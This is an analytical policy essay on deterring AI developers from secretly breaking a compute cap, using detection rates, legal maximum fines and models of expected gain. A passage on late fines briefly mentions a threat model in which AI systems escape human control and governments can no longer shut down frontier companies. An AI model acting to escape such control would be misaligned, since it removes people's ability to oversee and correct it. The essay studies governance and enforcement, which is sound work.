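Anthropic's customers could also leave easily. Many pay by usage and make no multi-year commitment. Half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but these customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it in the third quarter. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which invest in Anthropic and compete with it. PitchBook's estimate of rapidly growing spending is consistent with this, because a customer may spend more every month and still switch as soon as a better model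 appears.

Garfinkle (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* that AI could become a commodity, a product that buyers choose mainly by price. Anthropic spent over $3 billion on marketing in the first half of 2026, about a third of what it spent on compute for research. A company would have less need to spend so much on marketing if its technical lead guaranteed its sales.

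Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a broader reason for doubt in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change the way they work, which will take much longer. Slow adoption gives rivals time to catch up. If companies take two years to choose and install a system, and they start at different times, only about one in six will choose during a four-month lead. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Deciding which research to pursue is open-ended, so people may remain a bottleneck in AI research even after models write all the code.

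People who believe the winner will take all have a reasonable answer to most of this. All these leads came and went while every developer still depended on human researchers, so the evidence comes from a different kind of race than one in which AI does the research. Slow adoption by customers matters less to a developer that can use its own AI to start businesses, trade or invent things, which is roughly what Altman had in mind in 2019. Kapoor and colleagues also take the automation of AI research seriously, although they do not assume it will lead to superintelligence.

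The 2023 pitch is easier to check because it named dates. Its "subsequent cycles" have barely begun, so it could still prove right. But it referred to companies in the plural, and the developers leading in 2026 are largely those that led in 2023. This looks like a hard market to enter, with leaders that keep changing places. Being one of the leaders may then be worth a great deal, and being first among them may add much less. A four-month head start would add little for a developer securely in the group, but one about to drop out could gain far more from it, so deterring that developer would take a larger fine.

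### How much innovators keep

Even a permanent winner would have to share the value of its technology with customers. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American businesses outside farming kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. That figure counts only profits above the normal return on capital.

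That figure combines a low starting share with a rapid decline. Innovators capture about 7% of the benefit at first, and competition then reduces their profits by about 20% a year, while society keeps the benefit. With a discount rate *r* and a benefit that lasts forever, the innovator's share of the total is

0.07 · *r*/(*r* + 0.20).

At a discount rate of 9% this is 0.07 × 0.09/0.29, or 2.2%.

Suppose AI does all $30 trillion of work in Anthropic's addressable market and costs nothing to run. Valued at 20 times the yearly benefit, that work would be worth $600 trillion in 2036. If innovators keep 2.2%, their share is $13 trillion, or $3.3 trillion today at a 15% discount rate. Every company that contributed, including chipmakers, would have to share that amount. The three leading developers alone are worth about $4.2 trillion if Google's AI business is valued like the other two. Investors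 must therefore expect AI developers to keep a larger share than most innovators have kept.

They could be right, because Nordhaus's estimate is an average over many thousands of innovations, most of which other firms could copy without spending tens of billions of dollars on a data centre. The estimate also covers only how innovators and customers divide the benefit, so one developer could still take the innovators' entire share.

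Self-improving AI might slow the decline in the leader's profits. If they fell by 5% a year instead of 20%, the share in the formula would rise from 2.2% to 4.5%, and if they never fell, it would rise to 7%. A lasting lead alone would therefore roughly triple the winner's share. To capture more, the developer would have to charge customers a larger part of what its AI is worth to them from the start, which is difficult while competitors offer something nearly as good.

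Even a small share of the value would be an enormous sum to someone who believes the largest estimates. If innovators kept 2.2% of Russell's $13.5 quadrillion, they would have about $300 trillion.

### Sales talk and belief

Most of these statements come from people who were raising money. A company about to sell shares wants its market to look enormous, and it can safely exaggerate its addressable market because that figure isn't a forecast. WeWork, the office-rental company, claimed an addressable market of $3 trillion in a listing it later abandoned. The newsletter editor Fred Hickey called Anthropic's figure absurd, pointing out that it nearly equals the GDP of the United States. Brunicki expects professional investors to read the figure as a mission statement and forecast the company's cash flows for themselves.

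The 2023 pitch has the same weakness. A company that wants investors to commit quickly has a reason to tell them that nobody will be able to catch up after 2026, whether or not it believes this.

The risk factors in a prospectus have the opposite bias, because lawyers include every danger they can think of. Shareholders have a weaker case if the company warned them. Anthropic's warnings run to 94 pages. Its statement that it depends on having the best models is true of its business, but the lawyers would have included it even if the founders felt confident of surviving in second place. Mowshowitz, however, thinks that Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company.

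Decisions are more convincing when a company risks something by making them. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop alone while competitors pressed ahead, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had built its reputation on safety, and its willingness to put that reputation at risk suggests that its leaders feared falling behind.

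Nine months later they chose to fall behind by at least six weeks. A founder who was sure that the first would take everything, and who saw rivals close behind, would not have delayed pretraining that long. But Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and someone with that view might accept worse odds of winning in exchange for a safer race. The delay shows that Amodei weighs winning against safety, but it is weaker evidence about founders who worry less about the danger.

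Founders' beliefs will still matter after the companies go public. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. An independent trust elects the majority of the board, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees support them. Sceptical shareholders can sell, which lowers the share price, but they cannot outvote founders who think the shares are worth far more.

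### How much arriving first should count

The rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic offers a rough check on Gan's κ, which measures how strongly the market rewards early arrival. OpenAI had a head start of three and a half months, but Anthropic was ahead three years later. In a contest between the two, that head start would have given OpenAI a 57% chance of leading if κ were 0.075, and a 97% chance if κ were 1. This single reversal therefore counts heavily against very high values of κ but cannot distinguish 0.075 from zero. Customers can switch easily, rivals quickly match each other's models, and adoption is slow, which all suggest a value no higher than Gan's as long as people still do most of the research.

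A founder planning a secret violation is thinking about a later stage of the race and need not be certain what kind of race it will be. Suppose the founder gives a probability *q* to winner-take-all and otherwise expects Gan's baseline. In a contest of three equal developers, a four-month head start then raises the chance of winning by

67*q* + 7(1 − *q*) percentage points.

| Probability of a winner-take-all race | Rise in the chance of winning |
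|---|---|
| 0% | 7 points |
| 1% | 8 points |
| 10% | 13 points |
| 25% | 22 points |
| 50% | 37 points |

The table understates the effect on the gain, because the prize would also be larger if the winner took everything. With the figures from the $30 trillion market, the prize would be about $15 trillion instead of $2 trillion. For a founder who considers winner-take-all only 10% likely, that possibility would still account for almost nine tenths of the gain from better odds. Knowing whether the founder's *q* is 1% or 10% would help a regulator estimate the founder's expected gain far more than a more precise κ for the ordinary race would.

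## How likely a violator is to be caught and punished

The break-even fine is the amount a founder thinks a violation is worth, divided by the probability of being sanctioned. If a regulator expects to punish half of all violators but punishes only a quarter, it will set the fine at half of what deterrence requires.

### Five steps to a paid fine

Before a fine costs a violator anything, someone has to detect the breach, attribute it to the right company and prove it in court. An authority then has to impose the fine and collect the money. The sanction probability is the product

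*p* = detection × attribution × proof × imposition × collection,

where each factor is the chance of that step once the earlier ones have succeeded. Five likely steps can still have an unlikely result:

| Chance of success at each step | Sanction probability |
|---|---|
| 95% | 77% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 50% | 3% |

The overall chance of punishment can't be higher than the chance of the least likely step. If the chance of proof is 20% and each of the other four steps has a 90% chance, the overall chance is 13%. Making those four steps certain would raise it only to 20%, while doubling the chance of proof would raise it to 26%.

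Research on AI agreements deals mostly with detection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists attribution, ambiguous findings and enforcement as separate challenges that may be manageable.

### Price-fixing

Companies that fix prices also break the law secretly and for years at a time. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, estimated that a price-fixing conspiracy has at most a 13% to 17% chance of being indicted by US federal authorities in any given year. They had data only on conspiracies the government had caught, so they based their estimate on how long these had lasted. If conspiracies end at a constant rate, the share that ends each year is one divided by their average length in years. An average of six and a half years, for example, means that about 15% end each year.

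Later studies applied the same method elsewhere. Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, and Galano and García Oré (2026), in *Probability of Cartel Detection*, review several of them, and the second paper adds an estimate for Peru:

| Where | Cartels studied | Estimated yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 184 convictions, 1961–1988 | 13–17% |
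| European Union | 86 convictions, 1969–2007 | about 13% |
| Spain | cartels the authorities caught | 10.7% |
| More than 20 developing countries | over 200 cartels, 1995–2013 | 24% |
| Peru | cases decided since 1992 | 18–31% |

Harrington and Wei point out that many people misread these figures, including Harrington in an earlier paper. Cartels also end because their members fall out or the market changes. If a cartel has a chance *c* of collapsing by itself in a given year and a chance *d* of discovery while it is active, the rate at which cartels end is

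1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *d*).

The durations give only this total. A rate of 15% could mean that cartels never collapse and the authorities discover 15% a year, or that 10% collapse each year and the authorities discover 5.6%. In the second case the authorities would eventually catch 37% of all cartels, provided discovery is as likely in the year of a collapse as in any other. The share of cartels that escape discovery could therefore be anywhere from almost none to almost all.

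Studying only caught offenders creates a further bias if cartels differ. Cartels that are easy to catch are overrepresented in the sample, and discovery ends them early, so the average life looks too short. But unstable cartels often collapse before anyone notices them, so the sample also misses many short-lived cartels, which makes the average life look too long. In Harrington and Wei's simulations the two effects partly cancel, and the error is usually below 20%. Their corrected estimate is a 17% chance each year that a cartel collapses, is discovered or both. Selection bias is therefore a smaller problem than confusing collapse with discovery.

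Ormosi, in *A Tip of the Iceberg?* (2013), uses a method that ecologists use to count animals instead of relying on how long cartels last. Suppose an ecologist marks and releases 100 fish, then catches 50 more and finds marks on 10 of them. Since a fifth of the second catch is marked, the lake probably holds about 500 fish. Ormosi applied this method to 588 firms that the European Commission had caught between 1985 and 2009, treating firms caught more than once like recaptured fish. He concluded that the authorities discover fewer than a fifth of the firms in cartels. The method is weaker if firms become more careful after being fined. Davies and Ormosi also estimate that undetected cartels do at least twice as much harm to customers as detected ones.

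### Accounting fraud

When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, all of its clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to expose old frauds before becoming responsible for them. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses this extra scrutiny to estimate that only one third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. It also estimates that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

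If the new auditors exposed frauds at three times the usual rate, ordinary scrutiny would find at most one in three. It would find exactly a third if the new auditors caught every fraud, and less if they missed some, as they probably did. This figure covers the whole life of a fraud, unlike the yearly rates for cartels.

### From a yearly rate to the length of a race

If the authorities detect a violation with a constant probability *a* each year, the chance that they detect it within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *a*)^*t*. At 15% a year, the chance over three years is 39%, which is less than the 45% from adding the yearly rates because a violation can be discovered for the first time only once.

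| Yearly rate | Within 6 months | Within 18 months | Within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 7% | 14% |
| 15% | 8% | 22% | 39% |
| 25% | 13% | 35% | 58% |
| 50% | 29% | 65% | 88% |
| 80% | 55% | 91% | 99% |

Confusing an annual detection rate with the chance of detection over a cartel's lifetime can distort a fine. Guidelines that Peru's competition authority published in 2013 assumed a detection probability of 41% to 60%, for which Galano and García Oré found no empirical basis. Their central estimate of 25% a year gives a cartel that lasts three years a 58% chance of being detected, which is within the guidelines' range. Comparing the range directly with the annual figure makes it look far too high.

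The 18-month column applies to the reference violation because the violator finishes the takeoff period in that time. At the usual cartel rate, the violator would have a 22% chance of being convicted by then. That estimate is probably too high, because part of the cartel rate comes from cartels collapsing, and a developer acting alone has no partners to fall out with. If discovery accounts for only 5.6% a year, the chance over 18 months is 8%.

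### A breach inside known data centres

A regulator enforcing a compute cap would have some advantages over a cartel authority. It would watch a handful of companies instead of a whole economy, and those companies depend on enormous data centers full of traceable chips.

Suppose a developer has computing power equal to a million H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit. The reference violation uses a quarter of that, or 250,000 chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so 250,000 would draw about 325. Koopmanschap and Barten report in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above 10 megawatts, mainly through their cooling equipment. They caution that this threshold depends on a single analysis, in which an image classifier found every facility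 above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it. They also warn that deliberate concealment would make detection harder, and they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Investigators can also use purchase records to find hidden chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably identify the owners of most of the rest, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for.

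In the reference violation, the developer secretly moves declared chips that it already owns or rents from serving customers to research. This needs no hidden building, and the existing one looks the same from above and uses much the same power. Auditors could test whether the chips are training a new model or running a finished one. But even a perfect test of this kind would not distinguish finished models working as research assistants from those answering paying customers, because both use the chips in much the same way.

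A rational violator cheats in whichever way is hardest to detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore treats a regime's chance of detecting a violation as roughly that of its weakest part. If inspectors would find 95% of secret data centres but only 30% of mislabelled research, that chance is about 30%.

The breach is easier to find inside the company. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) expects frontier developers to track their compute meticulously, because they need to control costs and reserve hardware months ahead for large training runs. A violator would have to keep a second, false set of records that matched its electricity bills, its customer revenue and the records of the cloud companies it rents from. The cloud companies are a useful independent source, although several own shares in the developers. The main difficulty, according to the same paper, is sorting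 the uses of compute into categories.

That difficulty affects proof more than detection. A developer that exceeds the cap by two percentage points can plausibly argue about definitions. One that spends 50% instead of 25% has to explain away half of its capability research, which is much harder in court. Attribution should be the easiest step, since the chips are in declared data centres, unless the developer runs the work through an affiliate or a foreign subsidiary.

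Imposing the fine is partly a political decision. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a company could bribe the government to ignore a breach, but thinks this corruption would be easier to expose under a numerical limit than under one based on assessors' judgment. It also expects that the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. A government that had just lifted the cap for that reason would be reluctant to punish a company for having ignored it.

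### Employees who know

People inside the developer may matter more than satellites for detecting violations. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), by the same three economists who studied Andersen's clients, covers all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. It found that detection depended more on employees, the media and industry regulators than on investors, auditors or the securities regulator. Access to information and financial rewards both made people more likely to report a fraud, and the effect of rewards is the argument for bounties.

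AI researchers may have a further motive to expose a secret project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, suggests that they may fear what they are building. The forum post *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* adds that a secret is more likely to leak the more people know it and the more important it is.

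If *n* employees know about a violation and each independently reports it with probability *h* in a year, the chance of at least one report that year is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*. With 200 people and a 1% chance each, that chance is 87%. If only 20 people know, or if each of the 200 has a 0.1% chance of reporting, it drops to 18%.

The 87% is too optimistic because it assumes independence. A founder will choose loyal people for the hidden work, and they will all hear the same reassurances and share the same fear of retaliation. According to *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026), employees and contractors will probably notice many AI risks before any outsider does, but employees who report wrongdoing frequently face retaliation.

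Most employees would struggle to spot a breach of a compute cap, because an engineer can see that a training job is running without knowing how much compute the company uses in total. Perhaps a few dozen people in finance and infrastructure planning would see both the true figures and the reported ones. Rival developers could help detect a breach, since they lose most from a secret one and often hire each other's staff.

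### Estimates for AI agreements

Recent work on AI agreements estimates how much cheating could remain hidden, or how much detection an agreement needs, but not how often a regulator would catch a developer that exceeds a domestic cap. Koopmanschap and Barten, for instance, identify the facility sizes at which detection methods stop working, but they don't give an overall probability of detection or cover what happens afterward.

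The most specific forecast is in *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. It estimates how much compute China could divert if it began a year before the deal. A comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by a member of the group, quotes an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". The post stresses that the group remains very uncertain about covert projects.

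If a developer owned a tenth of the world's AI compute, the reference violation would involve 2.5% of the world total, which is above the top of that interval. A violation that large would be hard to hide if it required diverting physical chips. The estimate is much less informative about a developer that leaves its chips in place and misreports their use.

Gan's model of two countries calculates the detection that an agreement needs. If monitors find a secret advance at a constant monthly rate *m*, the chance that they find it within *w* months is

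1 − *e*^(−*mw*).

In Gan's example, deterring cheating requires a 32% chance of a finding within 12 months, which means an average wait of about 31 months. At the 15% yearly rate for cartels, the average wait would be 74 months, so monitors would have to work more than twice as fast as cartel authorities appear to.

### A fine that arrives after the race

In Gan's model, the time available to catch a violator also shrinks as a pause goes on. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumes development progresses faster the later it starts. The follower's catch-up time drops from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years. If monitoring doesn't change, the chance of a finding within that time falls from 32% to 17%.

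Punishing companies in time is harder, because a court case comes between the discovery and the penalty. If it takes a year to get from the first evidence to payment, only a breach discovered in the first six months of an 18-month race leads to a fine before the race ends. Even if the regulator detected violations at a rate of 50% a year, it would find 65% of them before the race ended but only 29% early enough to collect the fine by then.

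Whether a late fine still deters depends on what winning means. If the winner merely becomes the most profitable AI company, a court can collect the fine afterwards, probably more easily because the company has more money. The court would have to add interest to make up for the delay.

The winner of the race might be much harder to punish if it had the only AI able to do the work of top scientists. The government could depend on the company for defence or research, and the company could afford years of appeals and a lot of political influence. The AI Futures Project, in discussing how to define an AI takeover, mentions a point at which the US government can no longer shut down frontier AI companies. It is referring to AI systems that escape human control, but a government that could not shut down these companies could not collect a fine from them either.

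The violator in Gan's contest between companies wins 40% of the time. If a winner eventually pays the fine half of the time and a loser pays it 90% of the time, the chance that the violator pays is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 90% = 74%. If winners never pay, that chance drops to 54%.

### Fines on developers that kept the rule

If a developer that complies has a chance *p*₀ of being fined by mistake, the break-even fine rises to *G*/(*p* − *p*₀).

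Stricter enforcement can weaken deterrence if it raises the chance of punishing honest developers more than the chance of punishing violators. Suppose a lower standard of proof raises the chance of punishing violators from 40% to 50%, but also raises the chance of punishing honest developers from 2% to 15%. The gap between them falls from 38 to 35 percentage points, and the fine needed to offset a $100 million gain rises from $263 million to $286 million. The higher risk of wrongful punishment could also discourage developers from joining a voluntary scheme.

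Mistakes are most likely near the limit. If an honest developer spends 25% of its compute on capability research and 20% on safety research, and auditors reclassify a tenth of the safety work as capability research, they will put its capability share at 27%. A law that reserved its largest fines for developers above 35% would spare this developer and still punish one at 50%. Such a margin could plausibly keep *p*₀ at 1% or 2%, while 5% or more seems realistic without it.

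### A low, a middle and a high value

Three enforcement regimes give a reasonable range for *p*. In the weakest, the regulator relies on company reports and on whistleblowers with little protection. In the middle, outside auditors can periodically inspect internal records, and the law protects employees who come forward. In the strongest, auditors work inside the company with continuous access to its compute logs, and the law defines capability research clearly enough for a court to apply the definition.

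| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within 18 months | 35% | 60% | 85% |
| Attribution | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| Proof | 60% | 70% | 85% |
| Imposition | 70% | 80% | 85% |
| Collection, including late payment | 75% | 80% | 85% |
| **Sanction probability** | **10%** | **25%** | **50%** |

The entries are judgments and the totals are rounded, but evidence from other offences supports the lower two totals. The 35% for detection corresponds to 25% a year. This is higher than most cartel rates because those count only cases that reached an indictment or a decision, and more cases must have begun with a suspicion. For the low total, multiplying the 22% chance of conviction over 18 months by only the low figures for imposition and collection gives 11%. For the middle total, multiplying the one third of frauds that come to light by the middle figures for imposition and collection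 gives 21%.

No comparable record supports the high estimate of a 50% chance of being caught and punished, because no regulator has yet enforced a compute cap with auditors inside a frontier developer. A chance much above 50% would require near-certainty at every step, including the political ones. If the chance is 10%, 25% or 50%, the break-even fine is respectively ten, four or two times the gain from the violation, before any allowance for wrongful fines.

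These values assume that courts can still collect from most violators after the race. A founder who expects the winner to be beyond the courts' reach will count only fines imposed before the race ends. If a case takes a year and every fine imposed before the race ends is paid in full, the three probabilities fall to about 5%, 14% and 33%. Founders who expect the winner to escape the courts therefore see the lowest chance of a penalty, and they are also likely to value winning the most.

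## The largest fine the law allows and a company can pay

The compute cap is only a proposal, so no law yet sets a fine for breaking it. The maximum fines for related offences suggest what a compute law might allow. If lawmakers chose a much higher maximum, the limit would be what the company could pay.

### Maximum penalties in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines than the laws of California and New York. For general-purpose models, the maximum is 3% of a developer's worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*, as amended up to July 2026). The 3% limit therefore applies to any developer with revenue above €500 million.

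California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), though the state has already opened a registration portal for developers (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026).

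Two other European laws have higher limits but cover different offences. The maximum fine for price-fixing and similar conduct is 10% of turnover, according to the European Commission's *Fines for breaking EU Competition Law* (2021). The Digital Markets Act regulates large online platforms the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers". It allows fines of up to 10% of turnover, or 20% for a repeat offence, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital Markets Act*.

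The table applies these limits to three developers. It uses the third-quarter pace of revenue for Anthropic and OpenAI, and 2025 revenue of about $400 billion for Google's owner, Alphabet.

| Law or agreement | Maximum penalty | Anthropic ($68 billion a year) | OpenAI ($40 billion) | Alphabet ($400 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $2.0 billion | $1.2 billion | $12 billion |
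| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU competition law | 10% of turnover | $6.8 billion | $4 billion | $40 billion |
| EU Digital Markets Act, gatekeepers only | 10% of turnover | $6.8 billion | $4 billion | $40 billion |
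| The same, repeat offence | 20% of turnover | $13.6 billion | $8 billion | $80 billion |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | none | none | none | none |

The Digital Markets Act applies to Alphabet, which the European Commission has designated as a gatekeeper, but it would apply to Anthropic or OpenAI only if the Commission designated them too. Alphabet can be fined ten times as much as OpenAI for the same conduct, because the limit depends on total revenue and most of Alphabet's comes from advertising and other businesses outside the AI race.

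The current maximum fine for Anthropic is much lower than the table suggests. The AI Act bases the maximum on turnover in the preceding financial year. If that means the year before the decision, as it does in EU competition law, a fine imposed in December 2026 would be based on Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion and could not exceed $138 million. A fine imposed a month later would be based on 2026 revenue, probably about $50 billion, and could reach about $1.5 billion.

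The American penalties are tiny by comparison, since Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Prosecutors could try to count several violations. If a developer filed a false document every quarter for 18 months, and each counted as a separate violation, the maximum fine would be $6 million in California and $16 million in New York.

Both states had considered larger penalties. California reduced its maximum from $10 million while amending the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis that lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters. New York's maximums were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones before it amended its law (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). A stricter California bill, vetoed in 2024, would have made the maximum fine grow with developers' spending. It set the maximum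 at 10% of the cost of a model's compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model whose compute cost $5 billion, those maximums would have been $500 million and $1.5 billion.

### What these laws would punish

A developer that exceeded a compute cap would probably break existing laws only by lying about it. The RAISE Act prohibits materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and it penalizes a large developer for not following its own published safety framework. If a developer wrote the 25% cap into that framework and then secretly used 50%, it would risk a fine of up to $1 million. Under the AI Act, a developer that gave the Commission false compute figures in response to a formal request would risk a fine of 3% of its turnover.

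The AI Act may not cover the secret model itself. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), the Institute for Law & AI explains that the Act applies to models on the EU market and that its reach over unreleased models is uncertain. Some legal scholars think a model intended for that market must comply from the start of development, although the Commission cannot enforce the rules until the model launches. A violator that used its secret model only for research might never launch it.

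The White House Accord would not fill this gap. Its signatories promise internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. Gan notes that the text leaves open whether to make these steps law. Even if they became law, each developer could still choose its own speed. The outside auditors might notice a hidden research programme, but the Accord does not require anyone to publish what they find.

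A compute law could calculate fines the way the European Commission does for competition offences. The Commission starts with up to 30% of a company's yearly sales of the product concerned and multiplies this by the length of the offence in years. A secret model has no sales, so a compute law would have to start from the developer's whole revenue. At 30%, an 18-month violation would bring a fine of 45% of yearly revenue, or $31 billion for Anthropic. The 10% limit would cut this to $6.8 billion. A violator would reach that limit after four months, and continuing for another year would not increase the fine, which is the weakness Stigler saw in flat penalties.

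Regulators also tend to fine companies less than the law allows. *The EU Digital Markets Act Two Years On* (de Moncuit, Jannausch and Wilks, 2025) reports that the first fines under the Act, in 2025, were in the hundreds of millions and well under the limit of 10% of turnover.

### What a court could collect

Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, out of $141 billion it had raised, according to Mowshowitz. In November its IPO brought in about $81 billion more, though some of that went to existing shareholders. But $70.7 billion of its purchase and lease obligations falls due within a year. A fine that took all its cash would leave it unable to pay its suppliers unless it found new investors.

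OpenAI would need new investors even sooner, because it already expects to spend far more than it takes in. Alphabet, by contrast, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, so it could pay a $40 billion fine from five months of earnings at that rate.

A court or regulator could let a company pay over several years. The Digital Markets Act allows this by giving the Commission five years to collect a fine once the decision is final, and pausing that period while the company has been given time to pay. Suppose Anthropic had to pay 10% of its revenue for ten years. If revenue stayed at $68 billion, the payments would be worth $42 billion today, discounted at 10% a year. If revenue grew by 29% a year, the rate that would justify a valuation of $1.58 trillion, they would be worth about $180 billion.

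A fine could take at most the value of all a company's shares if the company is to keep operating, because the share price already allows for its debts. Closing the company would bring in much less, because its researchers would leave, its models would soon be out of date, and ordinary creditors come before punitive fines in a US liquidation. If Anthropic were liquidated, the $276.2 billion it owes three cloud companies might leave nothing for the government.

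The next table shows the average cost of each fine to a developer of Anthropic's size, at two sanction probabilities.

| What the fine takes | Amount | Expected penalty at 15% | Expected penalty at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act maximum, at the current pace of revenue | $2.0 billion | $0.3 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 20% of yearly revenue | $13.6 billion | $2.0 billion | $6.8 billion |
| All cash held in October | $131 billion | $20 billion | $66 billion |
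| 10% of growing revenue for ten years | $180 billion | $27 billion | $90 billion |
| The company's entire market value | $1.58 trillion | $237 billion | $790 billion |

### The judgment-proof problem

Shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but limited liability means they do not have to cover the company's debts, so any part of a fine that exceeds the company's assets goes unpaid. In 1986 Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. He showed that a party that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to be careful, because it ignores any liability beyond its own assets.

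For a company with assets *A*, the expected penalty is

*p* · min(*F*, *A*),

where min means the smaller of the two amounts. With assets of $100 billion and a 25% sanction probability, a $400 billion fine has an expected cost of $25 billion instead of $100 billion. A fine of $4 trillion would have exactly the same effect.

A developer could also limit how much a regulator can collect by running its hidden research in a subsidiary that rents chips and has almost no assets. EU competition law partly prevents this by letting the Commission base the 10% limit on the whole group's turnover if the parent had decisive influence over the subsidiary. The RAISE Act counts affiliates' revenue when determining which developers are large. A compute law would have to go further and make the parent company liable for the fine.

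A founder who sold shares before the discovery, or received dividends, normally keeps the money however large the company's fine is. A founder who had taken out $280 million, as each of the Amodeis did in the IPO, would still be rich if the company became worthless.

### When losing everything is not enough

Suppose a developer is worth *V* if it complies, and an undetected violation raises that value by a share *g*, to (1 + *g*) · *V*. If the authorities take everything from a violator they catch, cheating is worth (1 − *p*)(1 + *g*) · *V* on average. It is worse than complying only if

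(1 − *p*)(1 + *g*) < 1, which means ***g* < *p*/(1 − *p*)**.

The total-loss ceiling is the largest gain that the threat of losing the whole company can deter. At a sanction probability of 15%, it is 0.15/0.85, or 17.6% of the company's value. A developer worth $1.2 trillion would therefore cheat for any gain above $212 billion, despite the risk of losing everything. If the violation added 30% to its value, cheating would be worth 0.85 × 1.3 = 1.105 times as much as complying. At a sanction probability of 50%, the ceiling is 100%, so the violation would have to more than double the company's value to be worthwhile.

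The ceiling is the point at which the break-even fine with confiscation, *G*(1 − *p*)/*p*, equals the whole value of the compliant company. Lawmakers can set a larger fine, but nobody can collect it in full.

Wrongful punishment lowers the ceiling to (*p* − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*), where *p*₀ is the chance that a compliant developer loses everything by mistake. With *p* at 15% and *p*₀ at 2%, the ceiling falls from 17.6% to 15.3%. A 2% chance of losing a $1.2 trillion company would also cost a compliant developer $24 billion on average.

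The formula assumes that the decision-maker cares only about average outcomes, but most people give extra weight to avoiding ruin. Take a founder with $10 billion in shares and $280 million elsewhere, for whom every doubling of wealth is equally valuable. At a 15% risk of losing the shares, this founder would cheat only if the violation raised the company's value by more than 91%, compared with 17.6% for someone who cares only about averages. A ruinous fine therefore deters a cautious founder much better than the formula suggests. But people who bet their careers on building transformative AI may not be cautious, and they may care more about being first than about a second billion dollars.

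### Revenue, company value and the size of the prize

When people become more optimistic about transformative AI, a company stands to gain more from breaking the law. A fine based on the company's value also rises, but a fine based on last year's revenue stays the same.

The $1.2 trillion developer in the earlier example had a base value of $600 billion and a one-in-three chance of a $1.8 trillion prize, worth another $600 billion. If the prize doubles to $3.6 trillion, the developer is worth $1.8 trillion. A fine of half its value rises from $600 billion to $900 billion, while a fine of 10% of Anthropic's current revenue is still $6.8 billion. The gain from better odds doubles, but even the fine based on value rises by only half, because the base value has not changed.

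A fine that takes a company's entire value can outweigh the gain from a violation, however large the prize. If the violation raises the chance of winning from *w*₀ to *w*₁, the better odds increase the company's value by at most (*w*₁ − *w*₀)/*w*₀. A rise from 30% to 33%, for example, adds at most 10%. Total loss would outweigh that gain at any sanction probability above 9.1%, whether the prize is $1 trillion or $1 quadrillion. If the fine is based on past revenue, a large enough prize will always make the violation profitable.

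The same limit is much less reassuring in a winner-take-all race. If one of three equally matched developers were worth nothing apart from its chance of winning, and could guarantee victory by cheating, then cheating would triple its expected value. A fine that took its entire value would deter it only if the chance of being fined were above two thirds.

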